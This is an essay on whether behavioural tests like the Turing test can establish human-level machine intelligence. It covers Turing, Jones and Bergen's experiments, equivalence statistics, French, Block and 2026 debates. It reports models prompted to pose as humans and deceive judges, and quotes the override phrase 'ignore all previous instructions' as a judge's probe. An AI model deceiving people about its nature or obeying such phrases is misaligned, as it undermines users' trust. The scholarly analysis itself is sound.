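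A claim of human-equivalence doesn't need a single number. It only has to specify the abilities it covers, and testers can take those one at a time. Even within one ability, they don't need a scale with equal units. Most of the difficulty with mercury and alcohol thermometers was about such units, about whether the step from 40 to 50 was as big as the step from 50 to 60. Testing whether a machine does a task as well as a particular group of people requires only a comparison between them, much as a thermoscope can show which of two things is hotter without a numerical scale.

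The comparison is still riskier for a machine than for another person. The test has been shown to work only on people, so giving it to a machine extends it beyond its tested range, as Cavendish did when he used mercury thermometers near mercury's freezing point. Testers can again apply Pouillet's remedy of comparing different methods. They can give the system problems written after its training ended, have experts work beside it for months, and let hostile questioners look for its weak spots. These methods have different faults, so if all of them favour the machine, the evidence is much stronger than any one of them could provide. If they conflict, the testers will have found that the machine has some abilities without others that accompany them in people.

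## Testing by comparison with a human being

Testers can compare a machine with a person without first defining intelligence, much as assayers could test gold against a known sample before anyone could define gold. A judge questions both the machine and the person and tries to tell which is which. The person is the reference sample, so nobody has to list the components of intelligence beforehand or explain how a brain produces them. If the machine lacks something important, a good judge with enough time should discover this, even without knowing in advance where to look.

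### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known comparison of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper opens with the question "Can machines think?", but Turing declines to define its terms. He says that relying on the ordinary meanings of the words would reduce the matter to an opinion poll, and he replaces the question with one about a game.

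Turing's game begins with an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. In most later versions, a machine and a person both try to convince the judge that they are human.

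Turing compares interrogators' error rate when the man plays with their error rate when the machine plays, without specifying a pass mark. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 30% of games, a machine would have to fool them in about 30%. That figure would come from watching people play.

Turing limited the comparison to intellectual capacities. The players communicate by typed messages, which hide their looks and voices, because he saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. Within that limit, the interrogator may ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum, given after thirty seconds, is 105,621. It is too low by 100, a mistake that a person might easily make.

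Turing also wanted his test to allow machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had built them by largely experimental methods. Today's neural networks fit that description fairly well. He evidently did not think a builder or a judge needed a theory of the machine, let alone of the brain.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this forecast is separate from the criterion, though many people quote it as the standard for passing. It would be an odd standard, since a judge who is right 70% of the time can clearly detect some difference between the computer and a human.

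Turing conceded that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine played well anyway. So losing is weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, though winning may be good evidence that it is intelligent.

### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

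Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful recent versions of the Turing test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simplified game in which the judge talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They recognised actual humans as human only 67% of the time. With a single partner, the verdict depends partly on how suspicious the judge is, and a judge who expects most partners to be machines will also reject real people.

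*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used a design closer to Turing's, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must pick the human. The first results appeared as a preprint in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

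Jones and Bergen used a prompt to tell every language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt included the rules and some recent news. In some games it also described a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

With the persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without it, they picked the two models in 36% and 38% of games. They picked the two baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o without the persona, in 23% and 21%. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona were right 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. This result came about 25 years after the date he had in mind.

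Five minutes is short, so the published version includes a replication in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Even with three times as long, judges could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person, although an hour with a trained interrogator would be a much harder test.

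Most judges did not try to measure intelligence in the way Turing imagined. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most often right when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few tried this.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to do worse than in English, because less Finnish text is available for training and because spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the criterion they had declared in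 advance, which was that the judges' accuracy would not differ significantly from chance.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

That rule for passing has a serious weakness, because the fewer judges the experimenters recruit, the easier it is to pass. Suppose a machine plays four games and the judge spots it every time. A judge who was only guessing would do this 6.25% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so the machine's record is still "not significantly different from chance" even though it lost every game.

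*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. There may still be a large difference that the study was too small to detect. The 36 Finnish judges, for example, had an average score of 0.03 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), but their scores varied so much that a 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.30. If nobody were undecided, a score of 0.30 would mean that judges were right 65% of the time.

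Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check for this problem. Judges reliably spotted ELIZA, so they weren't all guessing, and the game could reveal a large difference. But the check doesn't establish how small a difference the game could detect.

To show that two things are equivalent, researchers first have to say how much difference they will tolerate. This is the equivalence margin. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Let p be the true rate at which judges pick the machine as the human, and δ the margin on either side of 50%. In the notation of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), adapted to the game, the two hypotheses are

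H₀: |p − 0.5| ≥ δ

H₁: |p − 0.5| < δ.

An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference big enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference. In the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, one test tries to reject the possibility that p is at or below the lower limit, and the other that it is at or above the upper limit. Researchers conclude equivalence only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the level of each test.

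Take a constructed example with a margin of 40% to 60%. Judges pick the machine in 56 of 100 games. The standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.050,

and multiplying by 1.645 gives an interval of 56% plus or minus about 8 points, or 48% to 64%. The rate doesn't differ significantly from 50%, so by the simpler rule the machine passes. But the interval extends beyond 60%, so the experiment has not shown equivalence. Now suppose that judges pick the machine in 560 of 1,000 games. The rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 53% to 59%, which is inside the margin, and the experiment has shown equivalence. The rate now also differs significantly from 50%. There is no contradiction in this, because the larger experiment has detected a real difference and shown that it is smaller than the one the experimenters decided to care about.

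Jones and Bergen set no such margin, but they published their counts, so anyone can apply one. The table gives the results of the same formula for the models that had the persona.

| Model and judges | Games won | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa, undergraduates, 5 min | 49 of 108 | 45% | 38% to 53% |
| LLaMa, Prolific, 5 min | 90 of 139 | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates, 5 min | 74 of 107 | 69% | 62% to 77% |
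| GPT-4.5, Prolific, 5 min | 111 of 147 | 76% | 70% to 81% |
| LLaMa, Prolific, 15 min | 84 of 151 | 56% | 49% to 62% |
| GPT-5, Prolific, 15 min | 89 of 150 | 59% | 53% to 66% |

None of the six intervals fits between 40% and 60%. LLaMa's results are mostly too imprecise to show whether it falls within that range. GPT-4.5 is clearly outside it because judges chose it as the human too often. A judge who knew about this pattern could identify the machine in about 73% of games by picking whichever witness seemed more human, so GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people might regularly beat the other.

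Their reply seems right if the aim is to test whether the machine is at least as good as a person at seeming human. Only the lower limit of each interval matters then, and five of the six intervals lie entirely above 40%, the exception being LLaMa with the undergraduates. The data therefore support the claim that most of these systems were not much worse than people at this game. That claim is weaker than indistinguishability but closer to what performance equivalence requires.

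### Choosing the margin, the judges and the questions

The 40% and 60% in the example are arbitrary, and in a real test someone would have to justify the figures chosen. Medicine sometimes has an outside standard for doing this. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100-millimetre line. A difference of 9 millimetres counts as the smallest that matters, because that is where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. Nobody has found a similar threshold for seeming human. When researchers have no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they can afford to detect, but a richer laboratory would then set a stricter standard for the same machine.

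Researchers can also report the tightest margin that their data support and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. For LLaMa's 15-minute games, that margin would be a little over 12 points either side of 50%, which a reader may count as equivalent if they accept differences of up to 15 points, but not if they insist on 5.

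The choice of judges matters at least as much. LLaMa won 45% of its five-minute games when the judges were undergraduates and 65% when they were recruited through Prolific. The students were talking to fellow students and could ask about campus life, but they also did better with nearly every line of questioning. In Finland, many judges relied on the false belief that colloquial Finnish was a sign of a human author. They did so in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2. Later judges may learn from this mistake, and the same model could then fail.

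Even if every human judge fails to tell a machine's answers from people's, the answers may match or the judges may be missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, then showed over 3,800 people pairs of answers, one human and one AI. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to pick out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick out the human's. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated the two kinds of answer with about 93% accuracy, so the answers did differ in ways that people mostly missed.

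Replacing human judges with AI models is not a general solution, at least for speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%. The medium also affects the result, since an artificial voice can reveal that a system is a machine when its typed words would not.

These choices do bring criteria back in. Counting *any* difference that *any* judge can find would be a useless way to avoid them, since any two people differ, and punctuating too well does not show that a machine's intelligence is defective. A tester who counts differences in reasoning but not in punctuation is already using a criterion. Huma Shah, a computing professor who has run Turing tests, raises a similar worry in *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM, when she asks how anyone can be building artificial general intelligence without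 agreement on what intelligence is.

This means that a modest form of premise 1 is true, but it doesn't support premise 3. The choice of margin, judges and questions, like the choice of which humans to compare with, depends on the purpose of the comparison and not on facts about the brain. A company that wants a chatbot to answer customers can use ordinary customers as judges, while someone who wants to know whether a machine can replace a physicist needs physicists. The side-by-side method doesn't require anyone to list in advance everything the judge might look for, because the judge can follow up a suspicion that nobody had when the test began.

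### French's seagulls

The cognitive scientist Robert French thinks this openness makes the game too demanding. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent. But he argues that only something that had lived a human life could pass, so the game is useless for recognising any other kind of intelligence.

He illustrates this with a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both but can't fly. So they give up on a definition and devise the Seagull Test. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and the candidate machine on another, and they certify that the machine can fly only if they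 can never tell the two apart. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds would also fail, because it only tests for flying like a Nordic seagull.

What French calls the subcognitive level, the unconscious network of associations that people build up over their lives, is the imitation game's equivalent of the seagull's characteristic dip. He describes several ways for an interrogator to probe it with typed questions. The first uses the time people take to recognise strings of letters as words. People recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after an unrelated word such as "dog". The day before the game, the interrogator collects average times from a group of people. During the game, she identifies the human as the player whose times are closer to those averages.

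If someone objects that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask for ratings instead. She might ask how plausible, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. English speakers tend to agree that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal and that "Flugly" is rather sweet for a teddy bear, because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". A machine cannot look these words up, because they don't exist. Ordinary words work too. French suggests rating dry leaves as hiding places, and gives them perhaps 4 out of 10, because children hide in piles of them, though no dictionary mentions this.

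French argues that banning such questions would ruin the game, because making analogies and sorting things into categories are central to intelligence and both depend on the same associations. Even physical differences would show up in the test. He imagines a person exactly like us except for having eyes on the knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would be different for this person and would leave different associations. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, he concludes that stronger versions of the test that include bodies are unnecessary because the typed version is already too hard. This conflicts with Harnad's case for testing robots.

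French concludes that the field may need "not simply a test for intelligence but rather a theory of intelligence". He expects this theory to be about abilities such as learning concepts, adapting them and making analogies, and he doesn't ask for a complete account of neurons. His conclusion therefore supports the argument against human-level AI less than it may seem to.

His objection is also much weaker when the question is human-equivalence. Islanders who wanted to certify an artificial seagull would be right to use the Seagull Test. Jones and Bergen have moved towards French's reading of the game, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the game is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". But performance equivalence doesn't require likeness in every respect. The person with eyes on the knees could be an excellent lawyer, and so could someone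 from a country where "Flugly" suggests nothing at all. French assumes that everyone in the game shares a culture, so most human beings would fail most versions of it. A machine could match people at every task anyone cares about and still fail because of a question about teddy bears.

### Whether only a human life can supply the answers

French's prediction that machines would always fail has fared less well than his seagulls. In 2001 Peter Turney replied to him in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* with a simple program that had no body and no experiences. It measured how strongly two words were associated by how often they appeared together on web pages, compared with how often they would do so by chance:

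PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The program scored 74% on synonym questions from tests of English for foreign students, and Turney argued that it could also give human-like answers to French's questions. A rejoinder from French's side, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed on simple examples because it ignored context and how the words in a question were related. The criticism of that program was fair, but later evidence has given much more support to the general idea that text contains traces of human lives. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT with 12 experiments from the psychology of language, on topics from the sounds of words to dialogue, and it reproduced the human pattern in 10.

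Evidence is mixed on whether judges can identify a model by talking with it about human experience. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, and they suggest that models have read a great deal about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. None of these judges used French's method of polling people first and comparing the answers, which would be a more sensitive test than conversation.

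That method has its own flaw. Suppose that people rate dry leaves 4 on average as hiding places, and that a typical person's rating differs from that average by about 2 points. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might differ by only 1 point. Over fifty such questions, the model would come closer to the average than the real person does, and an interrogator following French's rule would identify it as the human. She could treat answers that are too close to the average as suspicious, but a model could also learn to imitate a realistic amount of human variation.

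A machine could also fake human reaction times, although these come nearer to what organisational equivalence is about, since they are evidence of how a mind retrieves words and not only of what it says. Jones and Bergen programmed their AI witnesses to wait before replying, for longer when the messages were longer, so that they would not seem too quick. A machine that had the published average reaction times for "bread" and "butter" could likewise wait for the right number of milliseconds, and its times would match a person's although nothing like human association had produced them.

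## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A machine that delays its answers to match human response times behaves like a person for a reason unrelated to how people think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that could converse sensibly on any subject yet had no intelligence at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often treat this machine, which philosophers nicknamed "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to the imitation game.

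### The lookup-table machine

Block starts by giving the behavioural view its best form. Human judges can be too gullible or too suspicious, so he removes the judge and supposes that we can say what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument against this view runs:

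1. A conversation test has a fixed length, such as an hour, and people can type only so much in that time. The number of possible conversations is therefore finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list. Each time the judge typed something, it would find the stored conversations that began in the same way, pick one at random and type the next line.
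4. Within the hour, this machine could reply sensibly to anything.
5. The machine has no intelligence.

Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that the machine has no intelligence. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the conversation began. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because its processing would be just as simple.

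Block argues that keeping the length of the test secret would not defeat the machine, because its programmers would need to cover only conversations no longer than a human lifetime. Few people could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred.

The list would be absurdly large. Take an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and conversations of exactly 1,000 characters, which is under 200 words. Each character can be any of 27, so the number of possible conversations is

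27¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10¹⁴³¹.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A branching tree would save space because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. But if the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree must still cover about 27⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁷¹⁶, possibilities. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, according to Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), and a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle.

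Block thinks it doesn't matter that his machine is physically impossible, because he is attacking a definition. A definition has to hold in every possible case, including those the laws of physics rule out. If someone defined death as the moment when a body reaches room temperature, we could refute them by imagining a person who walked around at room temperature. Such a person is biologically impossible, but the example still shows that being dead is different from being at room temperature. In the same way, an impossible machine can show that being intelligent is different from replying sensibly.

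This reply works only against people who offer the test as a definition. McDermott reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's view that Turing never offered it as one. On their reading, Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks, so a machine too big for the universe is not a counterexample.

McDermott also doubts that the machine is unintelligent. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind. Another program could work out in advance what the model would say to every possible input, and store the answers in a lookup table. Software tools already do this on a small scale, for example by replacing 60 × 60 × 24 with 86,400 before a program runs. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program, because the table was produced by optimising an intelligent program.

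It isn't obvious that mental states would survive this treatment. Block could say that the thinking took place while the answers were being worked out, and that the table only records it. *Psychologism*'s critics also disagree about what shows that the machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* locates the problem in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. Still, most people who hear the example share Block's verdict, so the rest of this discussion can grant that sensible behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence.

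### Behaviour as evidence

Smoke doesn't logically guarantee fire either, but it is a good reason to call the fire brigade. What makes behaviour good evidence of an ability is that it is much more likely if the ability is present than if it is absent. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × P(behaviour | ability) / P(behaviour | no ability).

The lookup-table machine shows that the bottom probability is never exactly zero, but the sum above suggests that it is negligible for an exhaustive table. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Jones and Bergen's judges picked as the human about half the time, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. That is far too few to store 10⁷¹⁶ replies, so the model must produce most of its answers in some other way. The same reasoning applies to people, whose brains are also much too small to store that many replies.

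Block suggests a less extravagant way to fake a conversation, which is to combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, such as turning a user's statement back into a question. McDermott answers that nobody has come close to passing a serious test with such tricks, and that anyone trying to shrink the table enough would have to solve the real problems of AI. But a tester can't rule out every shortcut by counting, and must instead judge whether real ability explains a system's behaviour better than any shortcut does. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and it is central to a dispute that began in *Nature* in February 2026.

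### Chen and colleagues' case for machine intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They start from the common informal idea that general intelligence is the ability to handle nearly every cognitive task that people can. According to a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, they work out the concept from real and imagined cases, from Einstein to aliens and oracles, instead of stipulating a definition. They count people as generally intelligent and pocket calculators as not, and accept that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

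Erika Johnson's article for the university describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which almost no human has made. They concluded that the best language models had already reached the expert level.

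Chen and colleagues think fairness requires judging machines by their behaviour, because that is how we judge one another. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" when we judge whether other people are intelligent. We talk to people and watch them solve problems, and the evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive.

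This directly challenges premise 3, since nobody needs a theory of the brain to follow the method. The method also has an obvious gap, because tiers of evidence are only as good as the tests in them, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), a paper since revised to answer the article, points out. A high score may reflect ability or material the system met in training, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone. That is a reason to choose the tests more carefully, though other critics think no choice of tests would be enough.

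### Maudlin on knowing that the speaker is human

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying in a comment under the Daily Nous article, raises the lookup table and then disputes the comparison with other people. He argues that when we hear someone talk sense, we also know that a human being is talking. Each of us starts from our own case and credits others with intelligence when we have reason to think they are doing something suitably similar. We don't know how our own intelligence works, because "neurobiology is very, very hard", but we know that other people have the same sort of brain. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a shop full of convincing imitations.

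He is right that background knowledge counts, and the formula for odds shows how much. Suppose a candidate who can reason is 100 times as likely to do well in an interview as one who can't. For a human stranger, you might start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of their being able to reason, and a good interview would raise the odds to 100,000 to 1. For an unfamiliar machine, you might start at 50 to 1 against, and the same interview would raise the odds only to 2 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, but they show that Chen and colleagues can't assume that the amount of evidence that satisfies us about people is also enough for machines.

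More evidence can also overcome the machine's disadvantage. Another interview of the same strength would raise the odds to 200 to 1, provided that no single trick could explain success in both. The shopper could likewise check the suspicious apple by cutting it open, without knowing all of botany.

Maudlin goes further when another commenter asks whether excellent performance could ever be enough by itself. He answers, "No, of course not," citing the lookup table as proof. But the table proves only that performance doesn't guarantee intelligence. Performance could still be very strong evidence of it. Maudlin adds that language models have shown that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point Chen and colleagues dispute.

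His argument is a problem for premise 3 in any case. If knowing that a speaker has a human brain is useful evidence even though we don't know how the brain works, then people can recognise intelligence without the knowledge that premise 3 requires. Maudlin would even recognise intelligence in a silicon-based alien, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, although nobody would know anything about its neurons or whether it had any.

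### Vannacci on known mechanisms

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no alternative to explaining it by intelligence. But engineers designed language models, and we know they work by statistically optimised prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what they write, and that to establish general intelligence in a machine, researchers would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

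What engineers know best, however, is the training objective. For each position in a text, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. L is low when the network gave high probabilities to the right tokens.

Suppose that the training text includes the line "34,957 + 70,764 = 105,721", which is Turing's sum with the correct answer. A network could predict the ending because it had memorised the line or because it had learned to add. Either would reduce L, so we can't tell which happened just from knowing that engineers minimised L. To find out, we could test the network on other sums. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so it is easy to pick some that the training text is unlikely to contain. A network that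 had only memorised sums would fail on these.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, describing "next-token predictor" as accurate about the mechanism but misleading as a complete account of the system. Similarly, natural selection favoured whichever of our ancestors left more surviving offspring, but that doesn't mean people can't really do algebra.

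Vannacci could reply that he means the whole mechanism inside the trained network, not just the objective. But researchers don't yet know that mechanism in any detail. He accepts that internal complexity makes it hard to retrace how a model reaches its output, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the piece he is answering, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". What researchers have found so far doesn't obviously favour the deflating explanation. A commenter at Leiter Reports, who has reviewed this research with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, points to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They work on patterns that are new to the network, so the commenter thinks it is hard to describe them as filling gaps between remembered examples.

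Even a complete account might not explain an ability away. An engineer can explain every digit on a calculator's display by the switching of its transistors, but the calculator still adds, because that switching is how it adds. If neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain produces speech and problem-solving, the standard Vannacci sets for machines would also take away our evidence that people are intelligent. He could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, so the human mechanism counts whatever it turns out to be. That seems fair, but it makes the *kind* of mechanism important, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

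A better version of his objection is that we should prefer a deflating explanation when it predicts failures that real ability would not produce. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for the tasks, even in tasks it was not trained on. But when experimenters removed a task's instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, it often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It apparently wasn't relying on what the instructions meant. The experimenters learned this from its behaviour, by choosing a test on which the two explanations predicted different results.

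### Feser on definitions and imitation

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that we can't detect intelligence until we have defined it, and that Chen and colleagues' account breaks three ordinary rules for definitions. It is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because it doesn't separate real intelligence from imitation, much as "yellow metal" doesn't separate gold from pyrites. And it lists things that intelligent beings can do, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. Feser himself says intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning from one proposition to another.

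The account is loose. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that the article measures general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Anyone claiming that machines match people on nearly all human cognitive tasks has to specify whether those tasks include judging a gap in traffic or folding a shirt. If they don't, the claim is that machines match people in a narrower respect.

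But a loose definition prevents us from recognising something only if we have no other way to identify it. A miner who defined gold as yellow metal could still have used a hammer to tell it from pyrites. Chen and colleagues need good tests more than a good definition. Feser's definition would help in choosing those tests, which could check whether a system applies a newly invented concept correctly or follows an argument from premises it has never seen. His definition also doesn't mention the brain, so someone who accepted it would have a criterion for intelligence without any help from neuroscience.

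Feser doesn't think such tests could settle the matter. In his view, we already know that AI only simulates intelligence, just as we know that Penn and Teller only simulate magic, because we know what sort of methods each uses. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better performance only makes the illusion more convincing. He therefore rejects the idea of looking for the best explanation of the evidence.

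The analogy fails for performance, because a machine that finds a correct proof has produced a real proof that mathematicians can use, whereas a magician who appears to saw someone in half has not really done it. Feser may still be right that the machine understands nothing, but his argument needs more support than he gives it here. Neurons also respond to chemicals and voltages rather than meanings, so he has to explain why understanding is possible in a creature with neurons and impossible in a computer. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define imitation more neutrally, saying that a system mimics an ability when it produces the outward signs without the mechanism that the ability normally requires. By that definition, the network that memorised its sums mimics addition, while the one that learned to add does not. Researchers have to examine the mechanism to find out which kind of network they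 have.

### Systems built to pass a test

Buying fruit in Maudlin's shop is risky because somebody has been trying to fool the customers. The same concern applies to AI. Two people might pass the same driving test, one after two years of delivering parcels and the other after practising only on the examiner's usual route and memorising every junction. Even if they perform identically, the parcel driver's pass is much better evidence of being able to drive in another town.

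Designing a program to pass the test raises P(behaviour | no ability), the chance of passing without the ability the tester cares about, so a pass is weaker evidence. If a traffic-light control program unexpectedly did well in the imitation game, its success would be hard to explain without crediting it with some broad ability. A program designed to win the game needs harder testing, because its success might reflect only skill at the game. Just as a driving examiner can switch to a different part of town without warning, a tester can use tasks the designers did not expect and keep them secret beforehand.

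Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 to play the imitation game, but training on human text is close to training in how to sound human. Jones and Bergen also told it to convince the judge that it was human, and it won about twice as often with their chosen persona as without it. Its wins are therefore better evidence that it can seem human than that it has any broader ability. Skill at sounding human does little to explain a correct answer to a new physics problem, so evidence from Chen and colleagues' expert tier should count for more, as long as the problems really were new.

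*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply to *Nature* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, accuses developers of "teaching to the test" by training models on benchmark questions or on artificial data very like them. It cites medical models that stayed accurate when researchers withheld information essential to the answer, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A doctor who gave the right diagnosis without seeing the scan it depended on would arouse the same suspicion. This is a good objection to particular results, but not to testing with unfamiliar tasks, which the paper itself recommends when it argues that general intelligence means coping with novelty.

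### How much anyone has to know

None of these objections depends on ignorance about neurons. To dismiss the lookup-table machine, you have to know that it retrieves stored replies, which its engineers could tell you, but you don't need to know how a brain works. Block admits that he can't say what sort of rich processing intelligence requires, and he thinks he doesn't have to. You wouldn't need a theory of life to reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive.

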